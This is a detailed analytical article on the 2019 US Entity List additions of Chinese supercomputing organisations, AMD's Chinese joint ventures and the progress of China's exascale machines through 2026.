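# The June 2019 US Entity List additions of Sugon, Hygon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute

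## What the rule did, and the government's case for it

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and people to whom exporters may not send US-controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), maintains the list. On 24 June 2019 BIS added five Chinese organisations that work on supercomputers: the computer maker Sugon, three related companies that develop server processors, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a laboratory that BIS linked to the Chinese military. Two of the processor companies were joint ventures with the American chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), which had already licensed one of its processor designs to its Chinese partners. BIS had listed the telecoms company Huawei just over five weeks earlier, during the US-China trade war, and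 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Osaka at the end of the week.

### How a listing works

BIS set out the legal test in the rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019). The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that an entity has taken part in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a low bar, because the government doesn't have to show that the entity broke a law or has already acted against US interests.

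The End-User Review Committee applies the test. Commerce chairs the committee, the Departments of State, Defense and Energy sit on it, and the Treasury joins where appropriate. A majority can add an entity, but the committee must be unanimous to remove one or change its entry, so a single department can keep a company on the list.

Licence terms vary between listed entities, and for these five they were severe. Exporters needed a licence to send them any item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless there was a strong reason not to. It also withdrew all licence exceptions, the standing permissions that let exporters ship certain goods without applying. Cargo already on its way to a port of export on 24 June could continue.

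"Subject to the EAR" covers more than goods shipped from the United States. Winston & Strawn's *Five Chinese Entities Involved with Supercomputers Placed on Entity List* (2019), a law firm's note to clients, explained that the phrase also covers foreign products with a significant share of American content, and some foreign products made directly from US technology or software. A foreign supplier whose product fell outside those categories could keep selling it to Sugon. The rule restricted supply to the five organisations, but it did not freeze their assets or stop Americans from buying their products or holding their shares.

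### The five entities and their owners

BIS used "Higon" and "Hygon" for two different companies. Its "Higon" is the parent company in Tianjin, for which the rule gives the alias THATIC, short for Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment. Hygon Information Technology's draft prospectus for its Shanghai flotation (2021) lists the Chinese version of that name as the company's former name, and the registered address matches the one in the rule, including the room number. So BIS's "Higon" is the company that investors now know as Hygon. In the rule, "Hygon" appears only as an alias of a Chengdu subsidiary. BIS was not solely responsible for the confusion, since the prospectus also mentions a "Higon Austin R&D Center Corp."

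| Name in the rule | Usual short name | What it does | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon | Sugon, formerly Dawning | Builds supercomputers, servers and storage | Listed company; the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology has control |
| Higon | Hygon | Parent of the processor business | Sugon 36.44% in June 2019 |
| Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit | Chengdu Hygon | Designs and sells x86 server processors | Hygon 70%, AMD 30% |
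| Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology | HMC | Develops the processor cores | AMD 51%, Hygon 49% |
| Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Jiangnan Institute | Designed the chips of the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer | 56th Research Institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff, according to BIS |

(x86 is the instruction set of Intel's and AMD's processors, for which programmers write most server software. The two "institutes of computing technology" in the table are separate bodies, and the one behind Sugon is civilian.)

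BIS listed HMC (fourth row) even though an American firm, AMD, held the majority of it. The rule does not mention AMD and describes HMC only as having "a substantial ownership share by Higon through a second joint venture".

BIS also stated three times that Sugon was Hygon's majority owner. According to the share register, this was wrong. Hygon reported that Sugon held 36.44% from December 2018 until the summer of 2020, which made it the largest shareholder but not the majority owner. Before that, Sugon had held 25.52%, behind two state-owned investment companies in Chengdu. It overtook them by buying part of their stake at auction for 1.07 billion yuan. Sugon's share later shrank as Hygon issued new equity, falling to 32.10% by September 2020. Zhang (2025), in *China's Chip Industry Gets Its Defining Deal*, a report on a merger that the two firms later abandoned, put it at 27.96%.

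Sugon's stake in Hygon becomes a majority, 51.04%, if it is combined with the 14.60% that an investment partnership called Haifu Tianding held in June 2019. BIS did not spell out this calculation. According to Hygon's 2022 reply to the Shanghai Stock Exchange's second round of questions about its flotation, the partnership had been controlled since March 2019 by Nie Hua, who left Sugon that month after years as a director and senior vice-president. Sugon's president, Li Jun, was one of four core investors who had led the purchase of the partnership in 2017. The exchange asked whether Sugon in fact ran Hygon. Hygon answered that the executives had resigned and invested of their own accord, that the partnership voted independently, and that no special arrangement tied it to Sugon.

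Hygon says it has no controlling shareholder, and the make-up of its board gives that some support, since Sugon had nominated one of its eleven directors as of 2021. But several of Hygon's core engineers came from Sugon, and related companies accounted for all of Hygon's sales in 2018 and 87% in 2019. The rule could accurately have described Sugon as Hygon's largest shareholder, with close personal and commercial ties, and that would probably have met a test that requires only a significant risk. The error about ownership still matters because the published case against three of the five entities rested entirely on ownership.

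### The case for the listing

The government was concerned about exascale computing, which means computers that can perform at least 10^18 arithmetic operations per second (one exaflop, or 1,000 petaflops). A supercomputer's theoretical peak speed assumes that every arithmetic unit is busy all the time. The TOP500, the standard ranking of the world's fastest machines, instead uses a benchmark called Linpack (HPL), which times the computer as it solves a very large system of linear equations. The Linpack result is always below the peak, so a machine can have a theoretical peak above one exaflop without reaching one exaflop on Linpack. In June 2019 nobody had publicly reached an exaflop by either measure. China was close behind the leaders. Its TaihuLight ranked third in the world, and a Sugon machine with Hygon processors ranked 43rd, as Gong (2019) noted in *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity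 List with five more Chinese organizations*, published by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN.

Winston & Strawn linked computing at this scale to nuclear weapons, encryption and missile defence. A state that does not test its warheads by exploding them has to calculate how they would behave, and more detailed calculations need faster computers. The Daily Star's *US bars China supercomputer firms, institute from buying American parts* reported that a US government-led group had announced a $500 million exascale machine, Aurora, in March 2019 for nuclear weapons and other research. American officials therefore had reason to suspect that China might use its own machines in the same way.

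BIS named Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) as the leaders of China's exascale effort. Each was working on its own prototype. NUDT had been on the Entity List since February 2015 because, BIS said, it had used American processors and boards in supercomputers "believed to support nuclear explosive simulation and military simulation activities". BIS said NUDT had since kept buying under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University, through four addresses that were not on the list. The 2019 rule added the alias and the addresses to NUDT's entry.

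The disguise was easy to see through. "Guofang keji" is Chinese for "national defence technology", and all four addresses are in the same district of Changsha as the university's original entry. BIS did not specify what NUDT had bought, when, or from whom, so it is hard to tell whether the university deceived its suppliers or they failed to check. Either way, listing the university over nuclear simulation had not stopped American goods from reaching it.

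BIS listed the Jiangnan Institute on the grounds that a research institute of the army's General Staff owned it and that its mission was to support China's military modernisation. For Sugon, BIS cited the company's own statements, writing that it had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users" for its machines.

The government's case is reasonable. Of the three builders, NUDT was a military university already under restriction, and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute belonged to the army. Sugon was a commercial company, but by its own account it had military customers, and it was "heavily dependent" on Intel, Nvidia and AMD, according to Macau Daily Times' *US blacklists 5 Chinese groups working in supercomputing* (2019). If the aim was to keep American technology out of Chinese weapons simulation, it made little sense to restrict NUDT while supplying Sugon freely. Leaving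 Hygon off the list would have left Sugon with an affiliate that could still receive AMD's technology.

### How well the evidence holds up

The committee determined that Sugon and the Jiangnan Institute "are involved" in activities contrary to US interests. For Hygon, Chengdu Hygon and HMC, it found only a significant risk of future involvement, based on the chain of ownership that begins with Sugon. BIS did not accuse any of the three of supplying a weapons programme. The published case against them therefore depends entirely on the case against Sugon, which is one sentence long. The rule does not quote any of Sugon's public statements or name a military customer.

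People outside government did not get to test the evidence before the rule took effect. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from the usual requirements of advance notice, public comment and a delay before they take effect. BIS classed the rule as "not significant" for regulatory review and published no estimate of what it would cost American suppliers. The committee may well have seen more evidence than it published, since governments seldom release intelligence about weapons programmes, but outsiders have to take the central claim about Sugon largely on trust.

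Sugon responded by suspending trading in its shares. When trading resumed on 27 June, the price fell by the 10% daily limit. It opened down by the limit again the next morning but then recovered most of that loss, as Dou (2019) reported in *Sugon Stock Rebounds From Supercomputer Maker's Inclusion on US Entity List*. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Lu Kang, whom Gong quoted, objected to the US "cracking down on Chinese companies with national force" and promised measures to protect their rights. A China Radio International editorial complained that the listing broke an understanding that Trump and Xi had reached in Argentina the previous December. These were objections to American motives, and neither Lu's quoted remarks nor Gong's article, which is hostile to the rule throughout, disputed that the army owned the Jiangnan Institute or that Sugon had military customers.

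Gong presented the listing as leverage for the Osaka meeting, and this complaint about motives deserves some weight because Trump had already suggested that a trade deal might resolve the complaints about Huawei, as The Daily Star noted. But if the five were listed as bargaining chips, no deal had removed Sugon by June 2021. It was still on the Entity List then, under a different president, according to National Review's *The Biden Administration Is Letting a Dangerous Chinese Company Off the U.S. Government's Investment Blacklist* (2021).

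Later US government lists add only limited support to the case. In June 2020 the Department of Defense (2020) included Sugon in its first list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The law firm Wiley, in *Department of Defense Releases List of Companies Tied to Chinese Military* (2020), described these as companies that the department had found were owned or controlled by the People's Liberation Army. Taken literally, that description fits badly with Sugon's ownership. In mid-2021 its largest shareholder, with 18.36%, was the asset-management company of the civilian Institute of Computing Technology, and none of its top ten shareholders was recognisably a military body.

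A year later the Treasury left Sugon off a new list of companies in which Americans may not invest. National Review, which described Sugon as involved in testing nuclear and hypersonic weapons, asked why. A Treasury spokesperson replied that the department wanted its prohibitions to be "on legally solid ground". The reply suggests that officials doubted whether the existing designation would survive a court challenge, though it is not a finding that Sugon has no military role.

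Sugon is still on the Pentagon's list, which now rests on a different statute with a wider definition. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) lists Sugon only as "indirectly affiliated" with the army, the industry ministry and the commission that supervises state-owned companies, and does not describe the affiliation. It calls Alibaba and Baidu contributors to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of turning civilian technology to military use, but does not apply that label to Sugon. Neither Hygon nor the Jiangnan Institute appears, but the law covers only companies that operate in the United States, so their absence does not show that they lack military ties. The entry is weak support for what BIS claimed about Sugon in 2019, because the department also lists Tencent, best known for the messaging app WeChat, solely for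 an indirect affiliation with the army.

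## Did AMD give China technology that mattered?

AMD and THATIC, the Chinese company that BIS listed as "Higon", formed their joint ventures in February 2016. In June 2019, three days after the listing took effect, the Wall Street Journal published an investigation by O'Keeffe and Spegele (2019), *How a Big U.S. Chip Maker Gave China the 'Keys to the Kingdom'*. Current and former US officials told the paper that AMD had given China a vital technology and had structured the deal to get around regulators. AMD replied that it had acted properly throughout. The argument mixed up whether the deal was legal, how open AMD had been with the government, and how much know-how had reached the Chinese side. The evidence is much better on some of these questions than on others.

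### Why AMD wanted the deal

AMD needed money. It lost $660 million in 2015 on revenue of about $4 billion, according to its 2019 annual report, and by early 2016 its shares traded below $2. Some analysts were predicting bankruptcy when Lisa Su became chief executive in October 2014. Three weeks later she flew to Beijing, where a vice-minister for industry urged her to work with Chinese partners.

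Under the 2016 agreement, AMD licensed technology to the joint ventures for $293 million, payable over several years as they reached agreed milestones, plus a royalty on sales of any chips developed from that technology. AMD contributed patents in exchange for its shares in the ventures, and THATIC took on the cost of running them, so AMD had no obligation to put in cash. A second agreement in March 2017 covered development work and more intellectual property. AMD earned $86 million under it in 2018, on completion of the technology milestones, and expected separate royalties.

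O'Keeffe and Spegele slightly overstated the importance of the 2016 money when they called it "a lifeline". Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement* reports that AMD recorded $88 million in licence income in 2016. AMD still lost $498 million that year, and it raised far more than the licence income by issuing $805 million of convertible notes.

AMD also raised money from a Chinese deal separate from its processor licensing arrangement with THATIC. AMD (2015) announced a $436 million agreement under which Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics took 85% of two AMD plants, in Penang and Suzhou, that assemble and test finished chips. The Journal put AMD's payout from the sale at $371 million and presented it as a further boost from Beijing. AMD still owns 15% of these ventures and buys their services.

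### Two companies and one chip

The processor deal used two companies in Chengdu. HMC, in which AMD held 51%, held the licensed x86 technology, supplied the core parts of the processor and managed production. Chengdu Hygon, in which AMD owned 30%, designed the overall chip around those parts and sold the finished product.

One company could not have given both partners what they wanted. AMD wanted control of the company that worked with its designs. The Chinese side wanted a processor it could describe as home-grown, a goal of the Chinese government, so a Chinese-controlled company had to design and sell it. Stewart Randall, a consultant to Western technology firms in East Asia, gave the same two reasons for the structure in TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019), even though he attacked the Journal's investigation there.

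The product was a server processor called Dhyana, which used Zen, the core that AMD introduced in its own first-generation Ryzen and EPYC chips in 2017. People familiar with the deal told the Journal that Dhyana was similar to EPYC, except that AMD had left out its American encryption technology. AMD would have needed an export licence to include it. Leaving it out barely reduced the chip's usefulness in a supercomputer, where the priority is fast arithmetic.

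### The fight in Washington

Shortly before AMD announced the deal, Defense Department officials learned of a presentation in China in which the partners had promoted the venture as a way to make the country a leader in processors. The officials began looking for a way to unwind the deal, according to O'Keeffe and Spegele, whose sources included more than a dozen current and former government officials.

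Pentagon officials repeatedly pressed AMD to submit the deal to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). The Treasury leads this committee, which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks and can recommend that the president block them. AMD refused, arguing that CFIUS had no jurisdiction over this type of joint venture and that the technology was not state-of-the-art. The Treasury eventually agreed with AMD on jurisdiction.

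Commerce was making its own inquiries, and in June 2017 it sent AMD an "is informed" letter. Commerce usually uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The Journal described this one as a warning that Commerce suspected the deal violated export controls. AMD answered that it was complying with the rules.

By then the dispute had reached the White House. Robert Spalding, a retired brigadier general who worked on the matter at the National Security Council, accused AMD of keeping to the letter of the law while violating its spirit. In November 2017 Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger introduced a bill that would have let CFIUS review more joint ventures abroad. Companies and trade associations lobbied against that provision, and Congress dropped it before passing the law in August 2018. The Pentagon also took the unusual step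 of submitting the AMD deal to CFIUS without either partner's cooperation, but the case stalled.

The Entity List let officials get past this deadlock because BIS could cut off supplies to the Chinese partners without showing that the 2016 deal was illegal or that CFIUS had jurisdiction. The Journal had been asking questions about the partnership for weeks before Commerce acted, though that doesn't establish that the questions prompted the listing.

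AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, responded in a statement that Tom's Hardware printed in full. He said that AMD had briefed the Departments of Defense and Commerce and several other agencies from 2015, before it formed the ventures, and had received "no objections whatsoever from any agency". He also said that Commerce had told AMD in advance that the technology was not restricted, that it performed worse than other processors already on sale, and that AMD had put safeguards in place to stop its partners from reverse-engineering it to develop later generations. He alleged "several factual errors" in the article but did not identify them, and he did not mention CFIUS or the 2017 letter. The Journal told Fortune that it stood by its reporting.

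### Was the deal legal?

On the public evidence, the deal was legal. The Treasury accepted that CFIUS could not review it, and AMD said Commerce had cleared the technology before the company transferred any of it. The Journal did not report that any agency had penalised AMD or formally found a violation, even after the 2017 letter. The failed bill also suggests that CFIUS lacked clear power over foreign joint ventures, since Cornyn and Pittenger would otherwise have had less reason to seek it. How Commerce's inquiry ended remains unknown, and AMD did not publish the notice it relied on.

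Officials also complained that AMD had built the two-company structure to sidestep regulation. AMD said it had chosen the structure for business and technical reasons and to comply with the rules. The details O'Keeffe and Spegele reported fit AMD's explanation better. CFIUS lacked clear authority because the deal gave no foreign company control of an American business, and the same would have been true of a single joint venture in Chengdu. AMD avoided the need for an export licence by removing the encryption features, which it could also have done with one company. The second company helped the partners market the chip as Chinese, but it is less clear which American rule it helped them avoid.

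That does not make the officials' concern unreasonable. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) described the deal as being in a legal grey area, outside the usual controls on technology transfer. AMD had found a lawful way to send an advanced processor design to a partner with military customers. Officials who thought this should not be allowed were objecting to the law at least as much as to AMD.

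### Was AMD candid with regulators?

This is the least settled part of the dispute. AMD's claim to have briefed the government from 2015 is specific, and the Journal's account does not contradict it. A 2015 briefing to the Pentagon is also consistent with the Pentagon's alarm in early 2016, after it heard what the partners were telling a Chinese audience.

Wolin's claim that there were "no objections whatsoever" is harder to accept. If the Journal is right, Pentagon officials spent months asking AMD to submit the deal for a security review, and Commerce later warned the company about a possible violation. AMD might answer that nobody objected before it formed the ventures, or that a request to file with CFIUS is not an objection. But Wolin also denied any objections to the transfer of technology, which was still going on when the letter arrived. The work under the March 2017 agreement was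 not complete until 2018.

Pentagon officials also thought that AMD's modest description of the technology didn't match how its partners presented it in China. This is weak evidence that AMD misled anyone, because companies often exaggerate when promoting a new venture, and the partners had good reason to impress Chinese officials. Accounts within the venture differed in a similar way, though both could be true of a general-purpose server chip. Its American managers told employees that Dhyana was for commercial customers such as Baidu and Tencent, while Sugon told state media that x86 technology could serve China's exascale programme.

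AMD almost certainly knew about Sugon's military work, however. As late as December 2016, Sugon's website described contributing to China's "national defense and security" as its fundamental mission. BIS referred to public statements of this sort in the 2019 rule but didn't quote them. It is unclear whether AMD drew the government's attention to Sugon's military work. Patrick Moorhead, a chip industry consultant who used to work for AMD, called the company's lawyers the most risk-averse he had ever dealt with, but his opinion of them doesn't show what AMD told the Pentagon. The contents of the briefings would show that, but neither AMD nor the government has made them public.

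### How much did the Chinese side learn?

Spalding called the technology "the keys to the kingdom", arguing that "everything today is built on x86". Randall thought this absurd. The Taiwanese company VIA also holds an x86 licence, and in 2013 it founded a joint venture with the Shanghai government, Zhaoxin, to design x86 processors. China therefore already had access to x86, and the Journal was wrong to write that only AMD and Intel made such chips.

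But Zhaoxin's existence doesn't show that the AMD deal was unimportant. By Randall's own account, Zhaoxin had designed only lower-end processors and lagged well behind the leaders. A company with the right to use the x86 instruction set can make chips that run existing software, but its engineers still have to work out how to make those chips fast. AMD gave its partners a modern, competitive core, and nothing in Randall's article suggests that Zhaoxin had one.

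Randall also argued that "no IP really changed hands", because AMD controlled HMC. He was right that the Chinese partners did not gain ownership of AMD's designs or freedom to use them as they liked, but the phrase is wrong as a description of the whole deal. AMD's accounts record a licence of intellectual property and a contribution of patents, and Wolin himself referred to "the transfer of technology". AMD's 51% stake gave it control over HMC's decisions, but majority ownership does not stop a company's engineers from learning from the designs they work on.

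Randall's better argument was that a Chinese factory would struggle to make the processor from a stolen design. AMD had designed the chip for a production process at GlobalFoundries, a US-based contract manufacturer. The factory would have had to adapt the design to an older process with larger features, and he expected the result to be full of bugs and perhaps unusable. He concluded that the venture mainly let Sugon present AMD products to the Chinese government as domestic. Experts who spoke to the Journal were also unsure whether the partners could keep producing even the existing chip without AMD's help.

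China still depended on foreign factories to make its chips in 2019, but its engineers could have learned a lot from AMD's design anyway. Sun Ninghui, the head of the Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the plan was to bring in foreign technology, absorb it and then improve on it, as China had done with high-speed trains. He told a state newspaper that working with imported designs "gradually advances our ability to comprehend their core technologies".

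AMD's claim about performance also leaves out design knowledge, very little of which comes with a finished processor. Dhyana may well have been slower than the best Intel processors that Chinese customers could buy, and if so the deal gave them no faster chip than they could already get. But as a source of design knowledge, the technology was close to the best AMD had. In 2016 Zen was the company's newest core, and AMD had not yet sold a chip that used it.

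The deal did transfer technology that mattered. With it, THATIC's group brought a modern server processor to market within a few years, and Sugon used that processor in a supercomputer that made the TOP500. It was unclear in June 2019 how much of the technology the Chinese engineers understood and how much they could only assemble with AMD's support. Wolin did not describe AMD's safeguards, so they can't settle that question. The processors that Hygon designed after AMD's help ended are better evidence.

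### What AMD did after the listing

AMD said it had restricted sales to and purchases from the listed companies and had taken steps to prevent any further transfer of technology. At the Computex trade show a few weeks before the listing, Su had already told Tom's Hardware that AMD was not licensing any more designs to the venture. The partners would therefore have had only first-generation Zen, not its successor, Zen 2, even if BIS had never listed them. Political pressure may have influenced AMD's decision, but the listing did not cause it.

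The deal remained partly in place after the rule, although the Journal had expected the rule to force AMD to unwind it and Tom's Hardware had written that the rule "effectively shuts down the joint venture". At the end of 2022 AMD still held its shares in both companies, which it valued at zero, and was still earning money from the licence, since the rule did not stop its partners from paying.

AMD reports this income as "licensing gain", which it defined in its 2019 and 2022 annual reports as licence fees and royalties from the February 2016 agreement with the THATIC ventures. It recorded $60 million for 2019, all in the first quarter, before the listing. AMD then reported $12 million in royalties for 2021, and $102 million from royalties and a milestone for 2022.

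AMD was supposed to have stopped transferring technology after the listing, but the milestone payment three years later is not evidence that it broke the rule, because the partners could have reached the milestone with technology they already had. AMD did not say what the milestone was, but the payment may have been an outstanding instalment of the original $293 million. AMD had recorded $88 million of licence income in 2016, $52 million in 2017 and $60 million in 2019, which leaves $93 million. An instalment of that size, plus a modest royalty, would account for the 2022 figure.

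AMD's annual report for 2025 lists licensing gains of $34 million for 2023, $48 million for 2024 and $67 million for 2025. It is fairly safe to infer that this money also came from THATIC, although the report's joint-venture note covers only the packaging ventures. AMD's 2024 accounts put the $102 million from THATIC in 2022 on the same line as the gains for 2023 and 2024, and AMD reports its share of the packaging ventures' profits separately, as "equity income in investee".

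If the inference is right, AMD recorded $263 million from the licence between 2021 and 2025, compared with $200 million before the listing. These are small sums for a company with revenue of $34.6 billion in 2025. The income is more useful as evidence about the Chinese side, because the royalty depends on sales of products developed from the technology that AMD licensed in 2016. If the recent income is mostly royalties, its near-doubling between 2023 and 2025 suggests that those sales were still growing nine years after the deal.

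## Did the listing slow China's exascale supercomputers?

China was developing three exascale designs when BIS acted in June 2019, and only Sugon's relied on AMD's technology. The other two, from NUDT and the builders of the Sunway machines, used Chinese processors. Observers have since argued that the listing delayed Sugon's machine, that it could do little to slow the other two, and that it pushed China towards its own chips and towards secrecy. These claims could all be true. Sugon's machine was delayed, but the 2019 rule is only one possible cause.

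### The three prototypes

Each team finished a small prototype in 2018. Depei Qian, the chief scientist of China's national supercomputing project, described all three at a conference that November. *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes* (Feldman, 2018) reported what he said. Each prototype had 512 nodes, the linked computers that make up a supercomputer, and all three had almost the same theoretical peak speed.

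| Prototype | Peak speed | Processors in each node | Planned or actual successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugon | 3.18 petaflops | Two Hygon x86 CPUs and two Hygon DCUs, one of them switched on | Two-exaflop machine for Shenzhen, planned for 2022 |
| Tianhe (NUDT) | 3.14 petaflops | Undisclosed; Feldman presumed a Chinese Arm-based chip from Phytium | Tianhe-3 |
| Sunway | 3.13 petaflops | Two Chinese SW26010 chips, as in TaihuLight | OceanLight |

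The Hygon CPU came from AMD's Zen licence. The DCU, or "deep computing unit", is Hygon's accelerator, a chip that does large amounts of arithmetic in parallel while the CPU runs the rest of the program.

Sugon's targets for the full machine show how much depended on the accelerator. The company wanted 15 teraflops (trillion operations per second) from each DCU and about 1 teraflop from each CPU, with two of each per node:

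- 2 × 15 + 2 × 1 = 32 teraflops per node
- 1,000,000 teraflops ÷ 32 = 31,250 nodes for one exaflop

The DCUs would have supplied 94% of that speed. Feldman estimated that the prototype's DCUs delivered about 6 teraflops each, so Hygon had to make them two and a half times as fast. The CPU target mattered much less. If the CPUs had reached only half a teraflop each, Sugon would have needed about 32,300 nodes instead.

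Feldman (2018), in *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*, doubted that first-generation Zen was powerful enough for an exascale machine and warned that a US cut-off would "effectively scuttle" China's plans for home-made x86 supercomputers. The CPU's limited power was probably tolerable, because the CPU did little of the arithmetic. A cut-off was more serious, because the DCU accelerator seems to have drawn on AMD technology too. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a paper on simulating the steel in nuclear reactors, compares DCUs to AMD's MI60 class of accelerators and describes them as based on HIP, AMD's programming interface. It is unclear how much of the DCU's design came from AMD.

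### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

The Sunway exascale machine, OceanLight, arrived on time. In 2018 Yang Meihong, who ran the national supercomputing centre in Jinan, expected the full system in "the second half of 2020 or the first half of 2021", according to TOP500's *Prototypes of China's Exascale Supercomputers Point to Some New Realities*. The Next Platform, a trade site that relied on anonymous sources, reported that OceanLight ran Linpack at more than one exaflop in March 2021. BIS had listed the Jiangnan Institute, which designed the chips for OceanLight's predecessor, 21 months earlier.

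Tianhe-3 followed within months. At a conference in November 2021, David Kahaner, the founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, put OceanLight at 1.05 exaflops on Linpack and Tianhe-3 at 1.3, according to DatacenterDynamics. Frontier, the first American exascale machine, went into production in May 2022, according to *A Deep Dive On China’s “LineShine” All-CPU, Exaflops-Class Supercomputer* (Morgan, 2026). If the reports are right, China reached exascale more than a year before the United States.

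Neither project had much to lose from the 2019 rule. NUDT had been under restriction since 2015. The Sunway team had used network equipment from the foreign supplier Mellanox in TaihuLight, but the team's 2018 prototype already had a home-grown network chip. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made OceanLight's processor on a 14-nanometre process, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. Qian had said in 2018 that all the exascale technology should be "self-controllable", so the builders were already removing foreign parts before BIS gave them another reason to.

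### Did they really pass an exaflop?

China has never published a Linpack result for OceanLight or Tianhe-3, and the unofficial accounts disagree. Morgan now puts OceanLight at 1.22 exaflops, while Kahaner put it at 1.05. Some reports place OceanLight in Wuxi and others in Qingdao, and it was originally planned for Jinan. Asia Times puts Tianhe-3 in Tianjin, while Morgan puts it in Guangzhou.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Exascale Supercomputers* questioned the Linpack figures for both Chinese machines on more specific grounds. In 2021 a Chinese team used OceanLight to simulate a quantum computer and reported 1.2 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic. Linpack uses more precise 64-bit numbers, which many chips process at half the speed. The article asked how a machine could reach 1.05 exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic but only 1.2 in 32-bit.

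The Next Platform reported that OceanLight's processor runs at 14.03 teraflops in both single and double precision. The simulation used 41.9 million cores, which is every core in 107,520 of these processors. Together they have a peak of 1.51 exaflops in either precision, and the simulation reached about 80% of it. A Linpack score of 1.05 exaflops would be 70% of that peak, and TaihuLight reached 74% of its own. These figures don't prove that anyone ran Linpack in March 2021, but they show that a machine large enough to score an exaflop on it existed that year.

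The evidence that Tianhe-3 passed an exaflop is weaker. Kahaner gave a Linpack score of 1.3 exaflops, but told his audience he had heard it only two days before. Morgan credits the finished machine with about 1.57 exaflops on Linpack from a peak of 2.05. *Unfolding an Atomistic World*, which describes software run on Tianhe-3, gives a peak of only 1.6, and a machine with that peak could not realistically score 1.57. Kahaner's figure would fit that peak. Tianhe-3 probably did pass an exaflop, but its exact speed is uncertain.

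Because their chips were older, both machines had to be larger and use more electricity. OceanLight has more than 100,000 nodes, while Frontier has fewer than 10,000. OceanLight was first reported to draw 35 megawatts, compared with 21 megawatts for Frontier, which is slightly faster. Morgan argues that Beijing would accept the extra size and power use for designing aircraft and nuclear weapons. That seems right, and it limits what export controls could achieve here, since a state willing to pay for more nodes and power can make up for slower chips.

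### Sugon's machine for Shenzhen

Sugon had planned to deliver a machine of about two exaflops to the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen in 2022. At the November 2021 conference, Kahaner said it would probably be late. DatacenterDynamics explained that Sugon had meant to use its AMD-derived processor, and that the 2019 listing had disrupted the joint venture behind it. Earlier in 2021, Qian had said that Sugon would switch to a new version of the CPU and a Hygon DCU. Kahaner doubted it could do so soon.

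Shenzhen's planned two-exaflop supercomputer was delayed. According to state media, builders started on its hall only in November 2022 and were due to finish in 2025. In September 2023 Jack Dongarra, an American computer scientist who helps compile the TOP500 list of supercomputers, told the South China Morning Post that three Chinese exascale machines might already be running. Several outlets took this as confirmation of a third machine, but Asia Times found no evidence for it.

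Another report of a new machine also looks doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* described a system in Wuxi that seemed to use the same 390-core chip as OceanLight. That many cores would require about 49,000 chips, with a combined peak of roughly 0.7 exaflops. Researchers had already used more than twice as many cores on OceanLight, so the report may describe a job that ran on part of that machine.

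Hygon's chips did go into large machines. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* describes one called ORISE, with 7,086 nodes and a peak of 200 petaflops, in which each node has one Hygon CPU and four DCUs. That comes to 28 teraflops per node, not far below Sugon's target of 32, but it uses four accelerators instead of two. Sugon could in principle have reached an exaflop with about 35,400 such nodes. But that would have taken about 142,000 DCUs, compared with 62,500 under the original plan, and the machine that Shenzhen wanted would have taken twice as many. So the problem was probably more that Hygon couldn't make a fast enough accelerator, or get enough of them made, than that nobody could design the machine.

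This line of machines appears to have eventually grown much larger. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a Chinese system with 5,632 nodes, each with two 64-core CPUs and eight accelerators. The paper doesn't name the makers, but Hygon is a reasonable guess because the CPUs are described as "CISC-based", a term for the family of instruction sets that includes x86, and the lead authors work at the Institute of Computing Technology, which controls Sugon. The paper calls the system exascale, but its figures imply a peak of about 3 exaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't establish that the system would pass one exaflop on Linpack.

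### LineShine

Shenzhen eventually got its two-exaflop machine, LineShine, but without AMD-derived chips. TOP500 (2026) ranked it first in June 2026, with a Linpack score of 2.198 exaflops, more than 20% ahead of the American El Capitan. It was the first Chinese machine to lead the list since TaihuLight in 2017. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reported that it kept first place on the November 2026 list.

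LineShine's LX2 processor has 304 Arm cores, each with circuits for matrix arithmetic, so the machine uses no separate accelerators. Morgan says the Shenzhen centre designed the chip with Huawei, but the centre names no partner. Dongarra (2026) notes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* that neither the manufacturer nor the production process is public. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* suggests that the chip was made on SMIC's 7-nanometre-class process, but only by eliminating the alternatives.

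The gap in energy efficiency between Chinese and American supercomputers has narrowed considerably. LineShine draws 42 megawatts and performs 52 gigaflops (billion operations per second) per watt, against 61 for El Capitan, so it uses about 17% more electricity for the same Linpack work. OceanLight would have performed about 30 gigaflops per watt if it drew 35 megawatts. LineShine is further behind in the low-precision arithmetic used for AI, where it ranks fourth and runs at less than half El Capitan's speed. But BIS's stated concern in 2019 was exascale computing for military purposes, and weapons simulations generally depend on 64-bit arithmetic, in which LineShine leads.

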